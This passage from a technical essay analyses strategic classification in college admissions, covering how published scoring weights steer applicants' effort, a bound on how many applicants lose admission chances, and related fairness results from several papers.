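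| Published weights | Base performance (α·θ) | Improvement | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.872, 0.490), most improvement | −0.376 | 0.459 | 0.083 |
| (−0.894, 0.447), best selection | 0.671 | −0.257 | 0.414 |
| (0.4, 0.9), causal parameters | 0.030 | 0.363 | 0.393 |
| (−0.356, 0.934), college's optimum | 0.494 | 0.068 | 0.562 |

Average improvement falls from 0.459 to 0.068, which the college accepts because it gets much better students. The improvement is small because the college now penalises high test scores, so applicants lower theirs by 0.356 standard deviations. This takes 0.142 points off their college grades, while extra coursework adds 0.210. A college is unlikely to publish a negative weight on a test. If it ruled out negative weights, its best choice would be (0, 1), with an improvement of 0.225 and a sum of 0.525, so it would lose little.

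### How much the college gains

Vo and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated college that admits the top half of its applicants. With their estimate of θAO, admitted students earned an average college grade of 2.530. With the causal parameters the average was 2.511, and weights from an ordinary regression on admitted students' grades did equally well. Each average had a standard error of 0.006. The difference of 0.019 is probably real, but it is less than 1% of the average grade.

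The design of the simulation helps explain why the gap is so small. The test has no effect on college grades, and each kind of effort raises only one covariate. EEᵀθ* therefore points in the same direction as θ*, so the causal parameters already produce the most improvement possible. A rule can beat them only by selecting better students. The college's gain comes from using the test to pick out advantaged applicants, who have higher baseline scores and a noise term that is a full grade point higher on average. The result therefore doesn't show how much a college would gain if one useful covariate were much easier to improve than another. In the running example with α = (−0.6, 0.3), θAO beats the causal parameters by 0.169, though the example's numbers are invented.

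The simulation also violates the theorem's assumption of linearity. Vo and colleagues plotted base performance against each weight and found a relationship that is not fully linear. They note that θAO still did best, and suggest trying a partially linear model next. They justify assuming linearity on the grounds that the college can keep its weights within a small region, where a straight line approximates a curve well.

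That argument fails if the college admits by rank. Halving every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so base performance depends only on the direction of the weights and varies as much among tiny weights as among large ones. The formula for θAO is still right in the table of admission shares, but it can be wrong in other cases. With α = (−0.6, 0.3) describing weights of length 1, a college that admits by rank could publish the best-selection weights divided by 100. It would admit the same students as with the full-size weights, applicants would barely respond, and the sum would be about 0.67 instead of 0.562. This strange result arises because applicants in the model want points. Real applicants want places, so they would presumably respond to the tiny weights as strongly as to the large ones.

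### A rule for regulators

A college that cares mainly about selection might choose weights that lead applicants to do things that lower their later grades. To prevent this, Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require the cosine of the angle between θAO and EEᵀθ* to be positive, which means the two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. Improvement is γ times the dot product of the published weights and EEᵀθ*, so it has the same sign as the cosine. The requirement therefore ensures that applicants' responses raise their college grades on average.

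A rule can comply with this requirement and still achieve little of the possible improvement. For weights of length 1, the cosine equals the share of the greatest possible improvement that the rule achieves. The weights (−0.356, 0.934) have a cosine of 0.148, so the college complies even though it gives up 85% of the possible improvement. Any rule with positive weights also complies when both covariates have positive effects and each kind of effort raises only one of them.

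A college whose preferred weights break the requirement also has no reason to do more than the minimum. Suppose that γ is 0.1 instead of 0.25, with α still (−0.6, 0.3). The college would like to publish (−0.748, 0.663), which lowers grades by 0.060. The regulator's requirement forbids this, so the college does best by publishing weights almost at right angles to EEᵀθ*, close to (−0.490, 0.872). Grades then no longer fall, and the college loses only about 0.03 grade points on its own measure, but applicants' effort barely improves their grades.

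The average change in grades can also be positive while some applicants' grades fall. Suppose γ is again 0.25, the weights are (−0.356, 0.934), and a quarter of applicants find coursework twice as hard, so a unit of effort raises their grades by half as much. Their college grades fall by 0.090, while everyone else's rise by 0.068. The average change is still positive, so a regulator who checked only the average would approve the rule. The requirement also does not protect anyone's chance of admission, and Vo and colleagues derive a separate bound for that.

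Checking compliance requires an estimate of EEᵀθ*, which involves causal effects that neither the college nor the regulator can observe directly. If colleges reported their own estimates, the regulator would need a way to verify them.

### The burden on applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studies a different harm. In its model, each person is either qualified or not, and an institution accepts everyone whose features indicate a high enough probability of being qualified. People can change their features at a cost, but this never changes whether they are qualified. The social burden of a rule is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. It includes the full cost even for those who would give up instead.

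If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold would be a probability of 0.5. When people do respond, some unqualified people get over that threshold, and the institution can become more accurate by raising it. Milli and colleagues proved that any rule more accurate than the 0.5 threshold also imposes a higher social burden. Accuracy rises with the threshold up to some point at or above 0.5 and then falls, so a more accurate rule must use a stricter threshold, which is never easier for anyone to reach.

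In an invented example, suppose the probability of being qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 1, acceptance is worth 1, and each rise of 0.1 in the apparent probability costs 0.4. People will then raise their apparent probability by up to 0.25 to be accepted. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above gets in, and the institution is right 69% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.75 restores the ideal cutoff, so that only people who start at 0.5 or above get in, and accuracy rises to 75%. But the social burden more than triples, from 0.17 to 0.56, partly because qualified people who start between 0.5 and 0.75 must now raise their apparent probability to get in, which they didn't have to do under the lower threshold.

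The higher burden can fall unequally. Milli and colleagues show that raising the threshold widens the gap in burden between groups if qualified people in one group tend to have weaker features or face proportionally higher costs to change them. (The result for weaker features also requires a condition on costs, which linear costs satisfy.) In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. With an assumed cost per point, the gap in burden grew steadily as the lender's threshold rose, though the size of the gap depends on that assumption.

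In Milli and colleagues' model, the institution can gain only by being stricter, so some harm to applicants is inevitable. The college in Vo and colleagues' model gains by changing what it rewards, which may leave applicants better or worse off. With α = (−0.6, 0.3), moving from the causal parameters to θAO raises the college's average by 0.169, while the total cost of applicants' effort falls slightly, from 0.045 to 0.043. In the aligned case, that cost more than doubles, but college grades also rise. The first case shows that serving the institution better need not demand more work from applicants, although effort spent differs from social burden, which measures what it takes to get accepted.

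Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, argue that effort need not count as a burden when people can truly improve, and instead measure how far a rule underestimates people's qualifications. They claim that accuracy, improvement and fairness in this sense are guaranteed to reach their best values together if the institution can publish the true relationship and people fully understand it. The college example contradicts this, since publishing θ* yields less improvement than publishing θAO. Xie and Zhang show more convincingly what can go wrong when people understand only part of a rule. In their hiring example, fitness for a job peaks at a skill level of 0.5, because more skilled applicants are overqualified. The company publishes the true curve, but applicants at 0.4 know only that it slopes upwards at their level. They train until they reach 0.8, and their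 fitness falls from 0.96 to 0.64.

The conflict that Milli and colleagues identified remains even when applicants can change their outcomes by changing their features. Góis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, applicants who care only about being accepted still lose on average when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. The institution becomes stricter, so fewer applicants get in and others have to work harder. But applicants can gain on balance if being wrongly accepted hurts them later, as when a student gets into college and then fails the courses.

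How harmful a wrongful acceptance must be for applicants to benefit from the stricter rule depends on how many people the rule affects. Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 and that the new rule leads 20% of applicants to improve instead of gaming the rule. It also turns away 10% who would have got in unqualified and 5% who would have got in qualified. Applicants lose an average of 0.05 in extra effort and 0.15 in lost acceptances, but 30% of them avoid a wrongful acceptance. They gain on average if each wrongful acceptance would have harmed them by more than 0.2/0.3, or two thirds of the value of getting in. Losing a home after defaulting on a loan might well be that bad, but failing one course and then recovering is probably much less harmful.

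## How far a change of rule can lower an applicant's admission chance

When a college publishes its optimal parameters θAO instead of the causal parameters θ*, some applicants get lower scores and therefore have a lower chance of admission. Vo and colleagues proved a limit on how many applicants' chances can fall by more than a given amount. Their result compares two published rules, whereas arguments about openness usually compare publishing a rule with keeping it secret. The same applicant can gain in one comparison and lose in the other.

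### Publishing a rule and replacing a rule

Suppose a college keeps its weights θ secret and applicants make no effort in response. An applicant with baseline B scores B·θ. If the college publishes the weights, the applicant responds and scores B·θ + γθᵀEEᵀθ. The gain, γθᵀEEᵀθ, is the same for every applicant and never negative, so if a higher score never lowers the chance of admission, publication lowers nobody's chance. A college with a fixed number of places couldn't raise everyone's chance at once. The effort is also worth making, because its burden on applicants is exactly half the benefit they get from the extra points.

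Suppose the college's admission function is Φ(ŷ), the share of a standard normal population that lies below the applicant's score ŷ. A score of 0 then gives an admission chance of 0.5, and a score of 1 gives 0.841. Consider an applicant in the college example with a baseline of (−1, 1), meaning a test score one standard deviation below average and grades one standard deviation above.

| Rule | Score if secret | Score if published | Chance if secret | Chance if published |
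| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ* = (0.4, 0.9) | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.691 | 0.806 |
| θAO = (0.872, 0.490) | −0.381 | 0.438 | 0.351 | 0.669 |

If the college will use θAO anyway, publishing it raises this applicant's chance from 0.351 to 0.669. But if the college would otherwise have published θ*, choosing θAO lowers the applicant's chance from 0.806 to 0.669. Vo and colleagues' bound applies to losses like this one, which come from publishing one rule instead of another.

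The first comparison is less favorable to publication if applicants guess at a secret rule, as they probably would. Suppose the college secretly uses θ*, but applicants believe it considers only the test, with a weight of 1. Each applicant puts half a unit of effort into the test and gains 0.4 points. If the college published θ*, they would make less effort in total and gain only 0.3625 points, so every score would be slightly lower. Applicants would still be better off with publication, because under the mistaken belief they spend 0.125 on effort to gain points worth 0.1 to them.

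Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study mistakes of this kind. In their model, an institution gives people an explanation of its rule instead of the rule itself. They call a response harmful if it leaves the person worse off, after costs, than not responding. People who respond to a simplified version of the rule can harm themselves in this sense, but people who know the full rule can't, because they can tell when doing nothing is better. A simplified version is safe whatever the costs are only if it never overstates the gain from a change that improves someone's score. The belief that the test has a weight of 1 fails this condition, because the true weight is 0.4. An institution can avoid the problem by recommending one specific change and stating the score that would result, provided people either follow the advice or do nothing. They will then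 follow it only when it benefits them.

Secrecy can also make an institution's own decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, point out that people who can't see a rule, as in credit scoring, try to learn it and game it anyway. They define the price of opacity as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and give a condition under which it is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of an institution's past rules because they can't see the current one. Hiding the rule can then raise the guaranteed upper limit on the institution's mistakes, by a factor of up to 10 if each past rule counts 0.9 times as much as the one that followed it.

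One could make the second comparison, between two published rules, by measuring how far applicants move. *Performative Power* (2022) does this for firms in general, comparing people's data under a firm's present action with the data the same people would produce under another action, such as an updated predictive model. In the college example, replacing θ* with θAO moves every applicant's covariates by 0.483 standard deviations, with test scores up by 0.472 and grades down by 0.102. This distance measures how strongly the college steers its applicants, but it can't show whose admission chances fall, because all applicants move by the same amount in the same direction.

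### The change in predicted outcome

The counterfactual change in an applicant's score is the difference between the scores that the same applicant would get under two rules, only one of which is in force. Each published score has the form B·θ + γθᵀEEᵀθ, so subtracting the score under θ* from the score under θAO gives

ŷ(θAO) − ŷ(θ*) = B·(θAO − θ*) + λ,

where

λ = γ(θAOᵀEEᵀθAO − θ*ᵀEEᵀθ*).

The first part, B·(θAO − θ*), is the reweighting term, which is the change the applicant would see if nobody made any effort and the college only weighted the baseline differently. The second part, λ, is the effort term, which is the points applicants earn through effort under the new rule minus the points they would have earned under the old one.

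The reweighting term differs from one applicant to another. If baselines average zero, it also averages zero, so a pure reweighting creates as many points as it destroys. The effort term is the same for everyone, provided that all applicants share the same E and γ. In the college example, the change in score is

0.472 × baseline test score − 0.410 × baseline grades + 0.457.

An applicant who is average on both covariates gains 0.457 points. Applicants lose points when their grades are much better than their test scores. An applicant with an average baseline test score loses points only if their grades are more than 1.12 standard deviations above average, and one with average grades loses points only if their test score is more than 0.97 standard deviations below average.

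The new weights alone account for 0.096 points of λ. If applicants kept making the effort that suited θ*, the results of that effort would be worth that much more under the new rule, because the effort raised their test scores most and the new rule gives the test more weight. The other 0.361 points come from the change in effort, mainly extra test preparation.

### From a lower score to a lower chance

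An applicant's chance of admission under the rule θ, given their baseline, is ξ(θ). The applicant's loss from the switch is ξ(θ*) − ξ(θAO). Corollary 3.3 in Vo and colleagues bounds the probability that this loss is greater than a positive number M.

**1. Only a fall in score can cause a loss.** The corollary assumes that the admission function is increasing. An applicant whose score rises or stays the same therefore has at least as good a chance as before. Everyone who loses must have a lower score under θAO, and by the formula above the size of the fall is

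B·(θ* − θAO) − λ.

**2. A small fall can't cause a large loss.** The corollary also assumes that the admission function is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some number L limits its steepness. If two scores differ by s points, the chances they give differ by at most L × s. A loss greater than M therefore requires a fall greater than M/L, or

B·(θ* − θAO) > M/L + λ.

The admission function Φ(ŷ) is steepest at a score of 0, where its slope is 0.399, so the smallest possible L is 0.399. A one-point change in score therefore changes an applicant's chance of admission by at most 0.399.

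**3. The reweighting term has a normal distribution.** The corollary assumes that the baseline covariates are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A weighted sum of such covariates is also normal, with mean 0 and variance equal to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. So the reweighting term B·(θ* − θAO) has standard deviation σ‖θAO − θ*‖, where ‖θAO − θ*‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights.

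**4. The rest is a normal tail.** Dividing both sides of the inequality in step 2 by that standard deviation turns it into a statement about a standard normal variable, which exceeds a number c with probability 1 − Φ(c), or Φ(−c). Therefore

P(ξ(θ*) − ξ(θAO) > M) ≤ Φ( −(M/L + λ) / (σ‖θAO − θ*‖) ).

Only the second step is inexact. A loss greater than M requires a fall of more than M/L, but a fall that large may not produce such a loss, because the admission function is less steep at most scores than at its steepest point.

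The college example has L = 0.399, λ = 0.457, σ = 1 and ‖θAO − θ*‖ = 0.625. For a loss in admission chance of more than M = 0.1, M/L is 0.251, so the bound is Φ(−0.708/0.625) = Φ(−1.133), or 12.9%. As M falls towards 0, the bound rises towards Φ(−0.457/0.625) = Φ(−0.732), or 23.2%.

Vo and colleagues' simulations do not test this bound. In the college example, one can check it by integrating numerically over all possible baselines.

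| Loss of admission chance | Bound on the share of applicants | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| more than 0.1 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| more than 0.2 | 6.2% | 3.2% |

### What the bound says about applicants

The probability in the corollary is a share of the applicant population. It applies to an applicant whose baseline is not yet known and is not a guarantee for any individual. If the college publishes θAO, an applicant with baseline (−1, 1) is certain to lose 0.136 in admission chance, and one with baseline (−2, 2) loses 0.391, falling from 0.913 to 0.523. The corollary shows that at most 1.1% of applicants can lose as much as the second, but the formula for the change in score is more suitable for a student who knows their own marks.

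Góis and colleagues define the "h-change" of a group as the average change in its members' utility when an institution replaces one classifier with another. If utility is the chance of admission, the h-change in the college example is positive. The mean chance rises from 0.602 to 0.719 because the fixed admission function lets the college admit more people when scores rise. This average hides the 23.2% of applicants whose chances fall. The corollary is more informative about these losses, although it doesn't identify the applicants affected.

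The bound is exact as M approaches 0 because it then involves no estimate of steepness. If the admission function is strictly increasing, exactly the applicants whose scores fall lose some chance of admission. If the function has flat stretches, some applicants' scores can fall without affecting their chances, so the share of applicants who lose some chance may be below 23.2%.

For larger losses, the bound is loose wherever the slope of the admission function is below L. One applicant has an average test score and grades three standard deviations above average. Their score falls from 3.06 to 2.29, a bigger drop than for the applicant with baseline (−1, 1). The Lipschitz condition alone would allow their admission chance to fall by 0.308, but it falls by only about 0.01 because both scores make admission almost certain.

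The bound is looser for a college with a sharper cutoff. Suppose the college's admission function is Φ(10ŷ), so that most of the change in chance occurs within a few tenths of a point of 0. Then L is 3.99, and the bound on the share of applicants who lose more than 0.1 rises to 22.0%. The actual share is below 6%, since most applicants are well above or well below the cutoff under both rules. However steep the function becomes, the bound can't exceed the share of applicants whose scores fall, so it is always somewhat informative. But for a selective college with a sharp cutoff, it gives little information beyond that share.

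### Any two published rules

Nothing in the four steps depends on one rule being causal and the other optimal for the college. For any published vectors p and q, the probability that replacing p with q costs an applicant more than M is at most

Φ( −(M/L + λ) / (σ‖q − p‖) ), with λ = γ(qᵀEEᵀq − pᵀEEᵀp).

Vo and colleagues need two further premises to ensure that λ is not negative: θ* has length at most 1, and selection and improvement align, so that θAO produces the most improvement of any permitted rule. Since θ* is a permitted rule, it can't produce more improvement than θAO. If u is Eᵀθ* and v is EᵀθAO, this means that u·u ≤ u·v. For any two vectors, u·v ≤ ½(u·u + v·v). Together these inequalities give u·u ≤ v·v, so λ, which equals γ(v·v − u·u), is not negative.

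If λ is at least zero, at most half of applicants become less likely to be admitted, because the reweighting term is as likely to be positive as negative and the effort term is never negative. The bound still holds without this alignment condition, but if λ is negative, more than half can become less likely to be admitted. The table shows four rules that could replace θ*, of which only the first is aligned. The admission function is assumed to be the same throughout. The last column gives the average improvement in college grades, which is 0.363 under θ*.

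| New rule | λ | Distance from θ* | Lose anything | Bound on losses above 0.1 | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.872, 0.490) | 0.457 | 0.625 | 23.2% | 12.9% | 0.459 |
| (0.750, 0.661) | 0.309 | 0.424 | 23.3% | 9.3% | 0.449 |
| (0.606, 0.795) | 0.163 | 0.231 | 24.0% | 3.7% | 0.421 |
| (−0.356, 0.934) | −0.017 | 0.757 | 50.9% | 37.9% | 0.068 |

The second and third rules lie between θAO and θ*. About as many applicants lose something under them as under θAO, but far fewer can lose a lot, because moving the rule closer to θ* shrinks the reweighting term and the effort term together. A regulator that counted only losers would therefore have no reason to prefer a modest change of weights to a drastic one.

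The last row shows the misaligned rule, which penalises high test scores. Applicants earn slightly fewer points through effort than they would under θ*, and just over half end up with a lower chance of admission.

The general formula also applies if the college switches from θAO to θ*. In that case, λ would be −0.457, and 76.8% of applicants would lose some chance of admission. With this admission function, adopting the causal rule would lower the admission chances of more than three times as many applicants as abandoning it would.

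### Whether the loss is unjust

Vo and colleagues say that using θAO "unjustly reduces" an applicant's admission chance, because it relies on consistently inaccurate predictions of what applicants will achieve. The applicant with baseline (−1, 1) is an example. If the noise in college grades averages zero for applicants with any given baseline, this applicant's score of 0.863 under θ* equals their expected college grade. θAO leads them to prepare more for the test, and their expected grade rises to 0.959, but their score falls to 0.438, which lowers their chance of admission.

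A second applicant, whose baseline is (1, −1), has an expected college grade of −0.041 under θAO, a full point lower than the first applicant's. Yet the second applicant's score is 1.201, which gives them a 0.885 chance of admission, compared with 0.669 for the first. Under θ*, the first applicant's chance would have been much higher than the second's, at 0.806 compared with 0.445.

This ordering conflicts with the meritocratic conception described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, which requires a selector to choose the best qualified applicant. The entry also distinguishes the best qualified candidate from the one who best serves the selector's interests, and the college example shows that these can be different people. The weight on the test lowers the first applicant's chance of admission in order to get all the applicants to work harder, which serves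 the college. That benefit may be a good reason to publish such a weight, but it doesn't show that the person with the higher test score will be the better student.

An institution that only wanted accurate decisions would not treat promising applicants this way. Góis and colleagues proved that if people can't change their features, a new classifier that makes fewer mistakes about those who would succeed must also accept more of them. The college in Vo and colleagues' paper is trying to raise grades, so this guarantee doesn't cover its applicants.

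Whether θAO is inaccurate depends on the noise, however. The causal parameters correctly predict how someone's college grade will change if their covariates change, but they need not be the best way to predict how two different people will do. Suppose that every extra standard deviation of baseline test score goes with another 1.2 grade points from factors the college can't observe, such as a supportive family. (The number is invented, and large.) The best forecast of college grades then gives baseline test scores a weight of 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 and baseline grades a weight of 0.9. Those weights point in exactly the same direction as θAO, so θAO ranks applicants correctly. Under θAO, the applicant with baseline (−1, 1) has an expected grade of −0.241, and the one with baseline (1, −1) has an expected grade of 1.159. θ* would have put them in the wrong order.

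Vo and colleagues' model allows for this kind of noise, so they can't infer that θAO underrates the applicants rejected under it just because it differs from θ*. It will underrate them in some populations and merely stop overrating them in others.

Someone might still object to θAO even though it forecasts better. If the test predicts success because it reveals a supportive family, θAO rewards applicants for their families. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people think choosing the best qualified is appropriate only when all candidates have had relevantly equal opportunities to become qualified. On that view, an applicant from a poor background has a grievance against θAO even if it predicts their grades perfectly. But the grievance is about social disadvantage, and switching to θ* would only partly address it, because baseline grades reflect family background too.

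A more basic reply is that no applicant has a right to be judged by θ*. Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument in The New York Review of Books about Marco DeFunis, whom the University of Washington's law school rejected although it would have admitted a minority applicant with his record. Dworkin argued that law schools use intellectual tests because the tests benefit the community, not because clever applicants are entitled to be judged by their intelligence. Any standard puts someone at a disadvantage, but applicants can demand that the school take their possible loss as seriously as anyone else's when it chooses the standard. The loss is acceptable if the community can reasonably expect to gain more than it loses, and if no policy without a comparable disadvantage would achieve roughly the same gain.

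Dworkin was defending racial preferences that he thought would make society more equal, a more important aim than raising a college's average grades, but his two conditions are still useful for judging a change of weights. In the aligned example, θAO raises every applicant's expected college grade by 0.096 compared with θ*, including the grades of those who lose some chance of admission. This benefit can be weighed against the losses, at least if rejected applicants can use elsewhere what they learned. The second condition is harder to satisfy, because the weights (0.750, 0.661) achieve 90% of the same gain while reducing the bound on losses above 0.1 from 12.9% to 9.3%. A college that chose θAO without considering such a compromise would have given little thought to the applicants who lose.

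The misaligned rule (−0.356, 0.934) does badly on both conditions, since it loses most of the improvement that θ* produces and lowers the admission chances of half the applicants. In return, the college gets a stronger intake. If the students it attracts would have done just as well at another college, the community gains little or nothing.

Whether applicants count as worse off also depends on using θ* as the point of comparison. If θ* was never in force, applicants lose nothing they once had. Compared with a secret θAO, publication helps all of them. Vo, Chau and colleagues compare responding with doing nothing, and by that standard no best response to a fully published rule is harmful. None of these standards is obviously the right one for deciding what a college owes its applicants.

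Milli and colleagues define social burden as the cost of the effort someone would need to make to be accepted, so it requires no assumption about how people actually respond. One can adapt it by calculating what it would cost the applicant with baseline (−1, 1) to keep the 0.806 chance of admission they had under θ*. The cost is 0.045 under θ* and 0.236 under θAO, more than five times as much. For someone with an average baseline, reaching the same chance costs 0.257 under θ* but 0.113 under θAO. The new rule makes admission easier for most people by making it much harder for those with good grades and poor test scores. Those applicants have a strong claim that this is unfair if their grades are the better guide to how they would do at college, and a weaker claim if their test scores add real information about their prospects that their grades do not.

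## The assumption that baselines are fixed and normally distributed

The applicants who lose most when θAO replaces θ* have good grades and poor test scores, so the number of losers depends on how common that combination is. Vo and colleagues set this frequency by assumption, treating baselines as independent normal variables with mean zero. They also assume that each applicant has the same baseline under both rules.

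### Where normality enters the proof

Most of the proof works for any population. Its first two steps give

P(loss > M) ≤ P( B·(θ* − θAO) > M/L + λ ).

The right-hand side is the share of applicants who would lose more than M/L + λ points if the college only reweighted their baselines. A college that had a list of baselines could count these applicants directly. The last step assumes normality to replace the count with a formula that needs only the standard deviation σ.

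The same step works for normal baselines with any mean μ and any covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each covariate varies and how the covariates vary together. Write d for the change in weights, θAO − θ*. The bound becomes

P(loss > M) ≤ Φ( −(M/L + λ + μ·d) / √(dᵀΣd) ).

Setting μ to zero and Σ to σ² times the identity matrix gives back the original.

The covariance matters because test scores and grades usually rise together. In the college example, raising the correlation between the two baselines from 0 to 0.5 lowers the share of applicants who lose anything from 23.2% to 15.1%, and the bound on the share who lose more than 0.1 from 12.9% to 5.5%. This is because fewer applicants have the uneven records that score lower under the new weights. Vo and colleagues assume independence, so they overstate the losses in this example.

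### A group with a different average

The mean can change the result much more, and in either direction. In a group of applicants who are strong in grades and weak in tests, with μ = (−0.5, 0.5), the average member loses 0.441 points through reweighting when the rule moves from θ* to θAO. This almost cancels the 0.457 points that everyone gains through effort. Nearly half the group loses some chance of admission.

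| Average baseline (test, grades) | Lose anything | Bound on losses above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| (0, 0) | 23.2% | 12.9% |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 48.9% | 33.4% |
| (−1, 1) | 75.1% | 60.9% |

In the last row, three quarters of the group lose, so the guarantee that at most half of applicants lose when λ is non-negative also depends on the zero mean.

A zero mean for the whole applicant pool is partly a choice of where to set zero. The college can subtract the average baseline from each covariate before it applies the weights, and the pool then averages zero whatever the raw marks were. It can't do this for every group at once unless it subtracts a different average for each group. So the bound could be badly wrong for the pupils of a particular school even if it is correct for the pool.

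The students in Vo and colleagues' own simulation don't fit the premise either. Disadvantaged students average 800 on the SAT, an American admission test, and 1.8 in school grades, while advantaged students average 1,000 and 2.2. If the groups are equally large, centring the pool puts the disadvantaged group about half a standard deviation below zero on the test and 0.4 below on grades, with the advantaged group equally far above. With those averages in the college example, about 27% of the disadvantaged group and 20% of the advantaged group would lose some chance of admission. The gap is modest because the disadvantaged students are behind on both covariates, and the two effects partly cancel. A group is exposed to the change of weights when it does much better on one covariate than the other.

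### Dropping the bell shape

A pool made up of two groups is not normally distributed, but this makes little difference if the formula uses the pool's mean and covariance. Suppose half the applicants come from the group with μ = (−0.5, 0.5) and half from the group with μ = (0.5, −0.5). The pool's mean is zero, and 28.2% of applicants lose something. A single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance gives 27.5%.

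Let Z be the number of points an applicant loses from reweighting, minus the average loss, and let s² be the variance of Z. For any positive number t, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that Z is at least t, using only the mean and the variance, whatever the shape of the distribution.

1. For any u ≥ 0, if Z is at least t, then (Z + u)² is at least (t + u)².
2. The average of (Z + u)² is s² + u². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability no greater than its average divided by that level. So P(Z ≥ t) ≤ (s² + u²)/(t + u)².
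3. The best choice of u is s²/t, which gives P(Z ≥ t) ≤ s²/(s² + t²).

In the college example, s² is 0.390. For a loss above 0.1, t is M/L + λ, or 0.708, and the bound is 43.8%, compared with 12.9% under the normal assumption. For a loss of any size, the bound is 65.1%, compared with 23.2%.

Lowering the 43.8% bound requires knowing more about the population, because one possible population comes arbitrarily close to it. In that population, reweighting takes 0.708 points from each of 44% of applicants and gives 0.551 points to each of the other 56%. Real marks rarely split into two such distinct groups. If the reweighting term has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, Gauss's inequality lowers the bound to 17.3%, which isn't far above the figure for a normal distribution.

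If the mean and variance are known, a non-normal distribution can raise the bound to at most 43.8%, but a shift in the mean can raise it to 100%. For the group with μ = (−0.5, 0.5), Cantelli's inequality gives 84.5%, which is too weak to be reassuring. A regulator checking the bound would learn more from each group's average marks than from a test of normality.

### Who applies

All these versions assume that an applicant's baseline stays the same when the rule changes. This is nearly true by definition for a single round of admissions, but the comparison also requires the same people to apply under both rules.

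*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies people who can't change their features and choose only whether to apply. A firm screens job candidates with a classifier and gives those who pass a trial period, which reveals whether they are qualified. A job is worth 1 to a candidate, and the trial costs them c. Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screening. The firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group, which is the share of the group's passing candidates who are qualified, and candidates apply only if their group's precision is at least c.

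Suppose c is 0.7 and the classifier passes 50 people from a group, 36 of them qualified. The precision is 0.72, so the whole group applies. If a looser classifier passes 60 people, 40 of them qualified, the precision falls to 0.67 and nobody in the group applies.

This gives the firm a great deal of power over which groups apply. Horowitz and colleagues proved that if the share of qualified people is below c in every group, and the firm can adjust its classifier separately for each, the classifier with the highest accuracy among applicants attracts only the group the firm can classify most accurately. They also simulated applications using two public datasets, with c at 0.7. A classifier trained without accounting for self-selection attracted an average of 3.0 out of 4 racial groups in one dataset and 5.4 out of 10 occupations in the other. A classifier trained to anticipate self-selection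 attracted an average of 1.1 racial groups and 1.8 occupations.

The proposed remedy requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. Groups then apply in order of their share of qualified people, so the firm can decide how many groups apply but can't favour particular ones. A public body could subsidise the cost of the trial for groups with low shares of qualified people.

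Published weights give applicants more information than a group average, but applicants may still decide that applying isn't worthwhile. Suppose people apply to the college in the example only if their chance of admission is at least one half. By numerical integration, about 18% of potential applicants would apply under θAO but not under θ*, and about 3% would apply under θ* but not under θAO. Moving from θ* to θAO reduces the second group's chances from at least one half to zero. Under the original bound, at most 0.3% of applicants can lose more than half, so the share with self-selection is about ten times the limit.

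It fails because a small fall in score can now cause a large loss. Someone whose chance would have slipped from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't apply, so their chance drops to zero, a drop that no finite L can bound. A college that looked only at the applications it received would also miss these people.

### Effort that carries over

A person's baseline can also depend on their past effort. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) models an institution that assesses the same person over several rounds with a sequence of published rules. Each person's internal state is their starting level plus the share of past effort they retain. Studying adds to this state because knowledge lasts, whereas copying an answer helps only once.

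Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example shows the effect. In one version, the test and homework marks each count for half, a unit of study adds 1 to both, and a unit of cheating adds 3 to one of them. In a single round, study is worth 1 point and cheating 1.5, so students cheat. If there is a second round and students remember everything, study in the first round is worth 2 points in total, so they study in the first round and cheat in the second. If they retain only 40% of what they learn, first-round study is worth 1.4 points over two rounds and 1.8 over three, so it takes three rounds to make study the better choice. A long enough series of assessments can get students to study as long as they retain some of what they learn and cheating has no lasting benefit.

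The main analysis assumes people have a fixed amount of effort, but an appendix instead penalizes effort by its square, as Vo and colleagues do. People then work hardest in the early rounds, because early effort benefits them for longer. The institution's best policy may also be to put all the weight on one covariate at first and move it to another later. For such an institution, comparing two permanent rules would leave out much of what applicants face.

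Carry-over changes the college example even if applicants look only one year ahead. Suppose they prepare over two years and keep all the gains from the first. If the college publishes θ* in the first year, baselines at the start of the second year average (0.4, 0.225) instead of zero. By the formula with a general mean, switching to θAO at that point lowers the chances of 18.8% of applicants. If we instead compare using θAO for both years with using θ* for both years, the effort term doubles to 0.914 and 7.2% of applicants have lower chances under θAO.

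These figures and the original 23.2% measure different things about the same two sets of weights. After the first year, an earlier rule has affected every applicant's baseline, so anyone who applies the bound has to say when the two histories diverge. The later they diverge, the more of the applicant's past effort counts as baseline.

### Sitting the test again

Applicants can also raise a test score by taking the test twice and reporting the better result. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who take a mathematics and a verbal test and may retake them once. A score depends on ability, effort and luck on the day. Effort made before the first attempt still counts at the second. Wealthier students face a lower fixed cost of retaking and find each unit of effort less burdensome.

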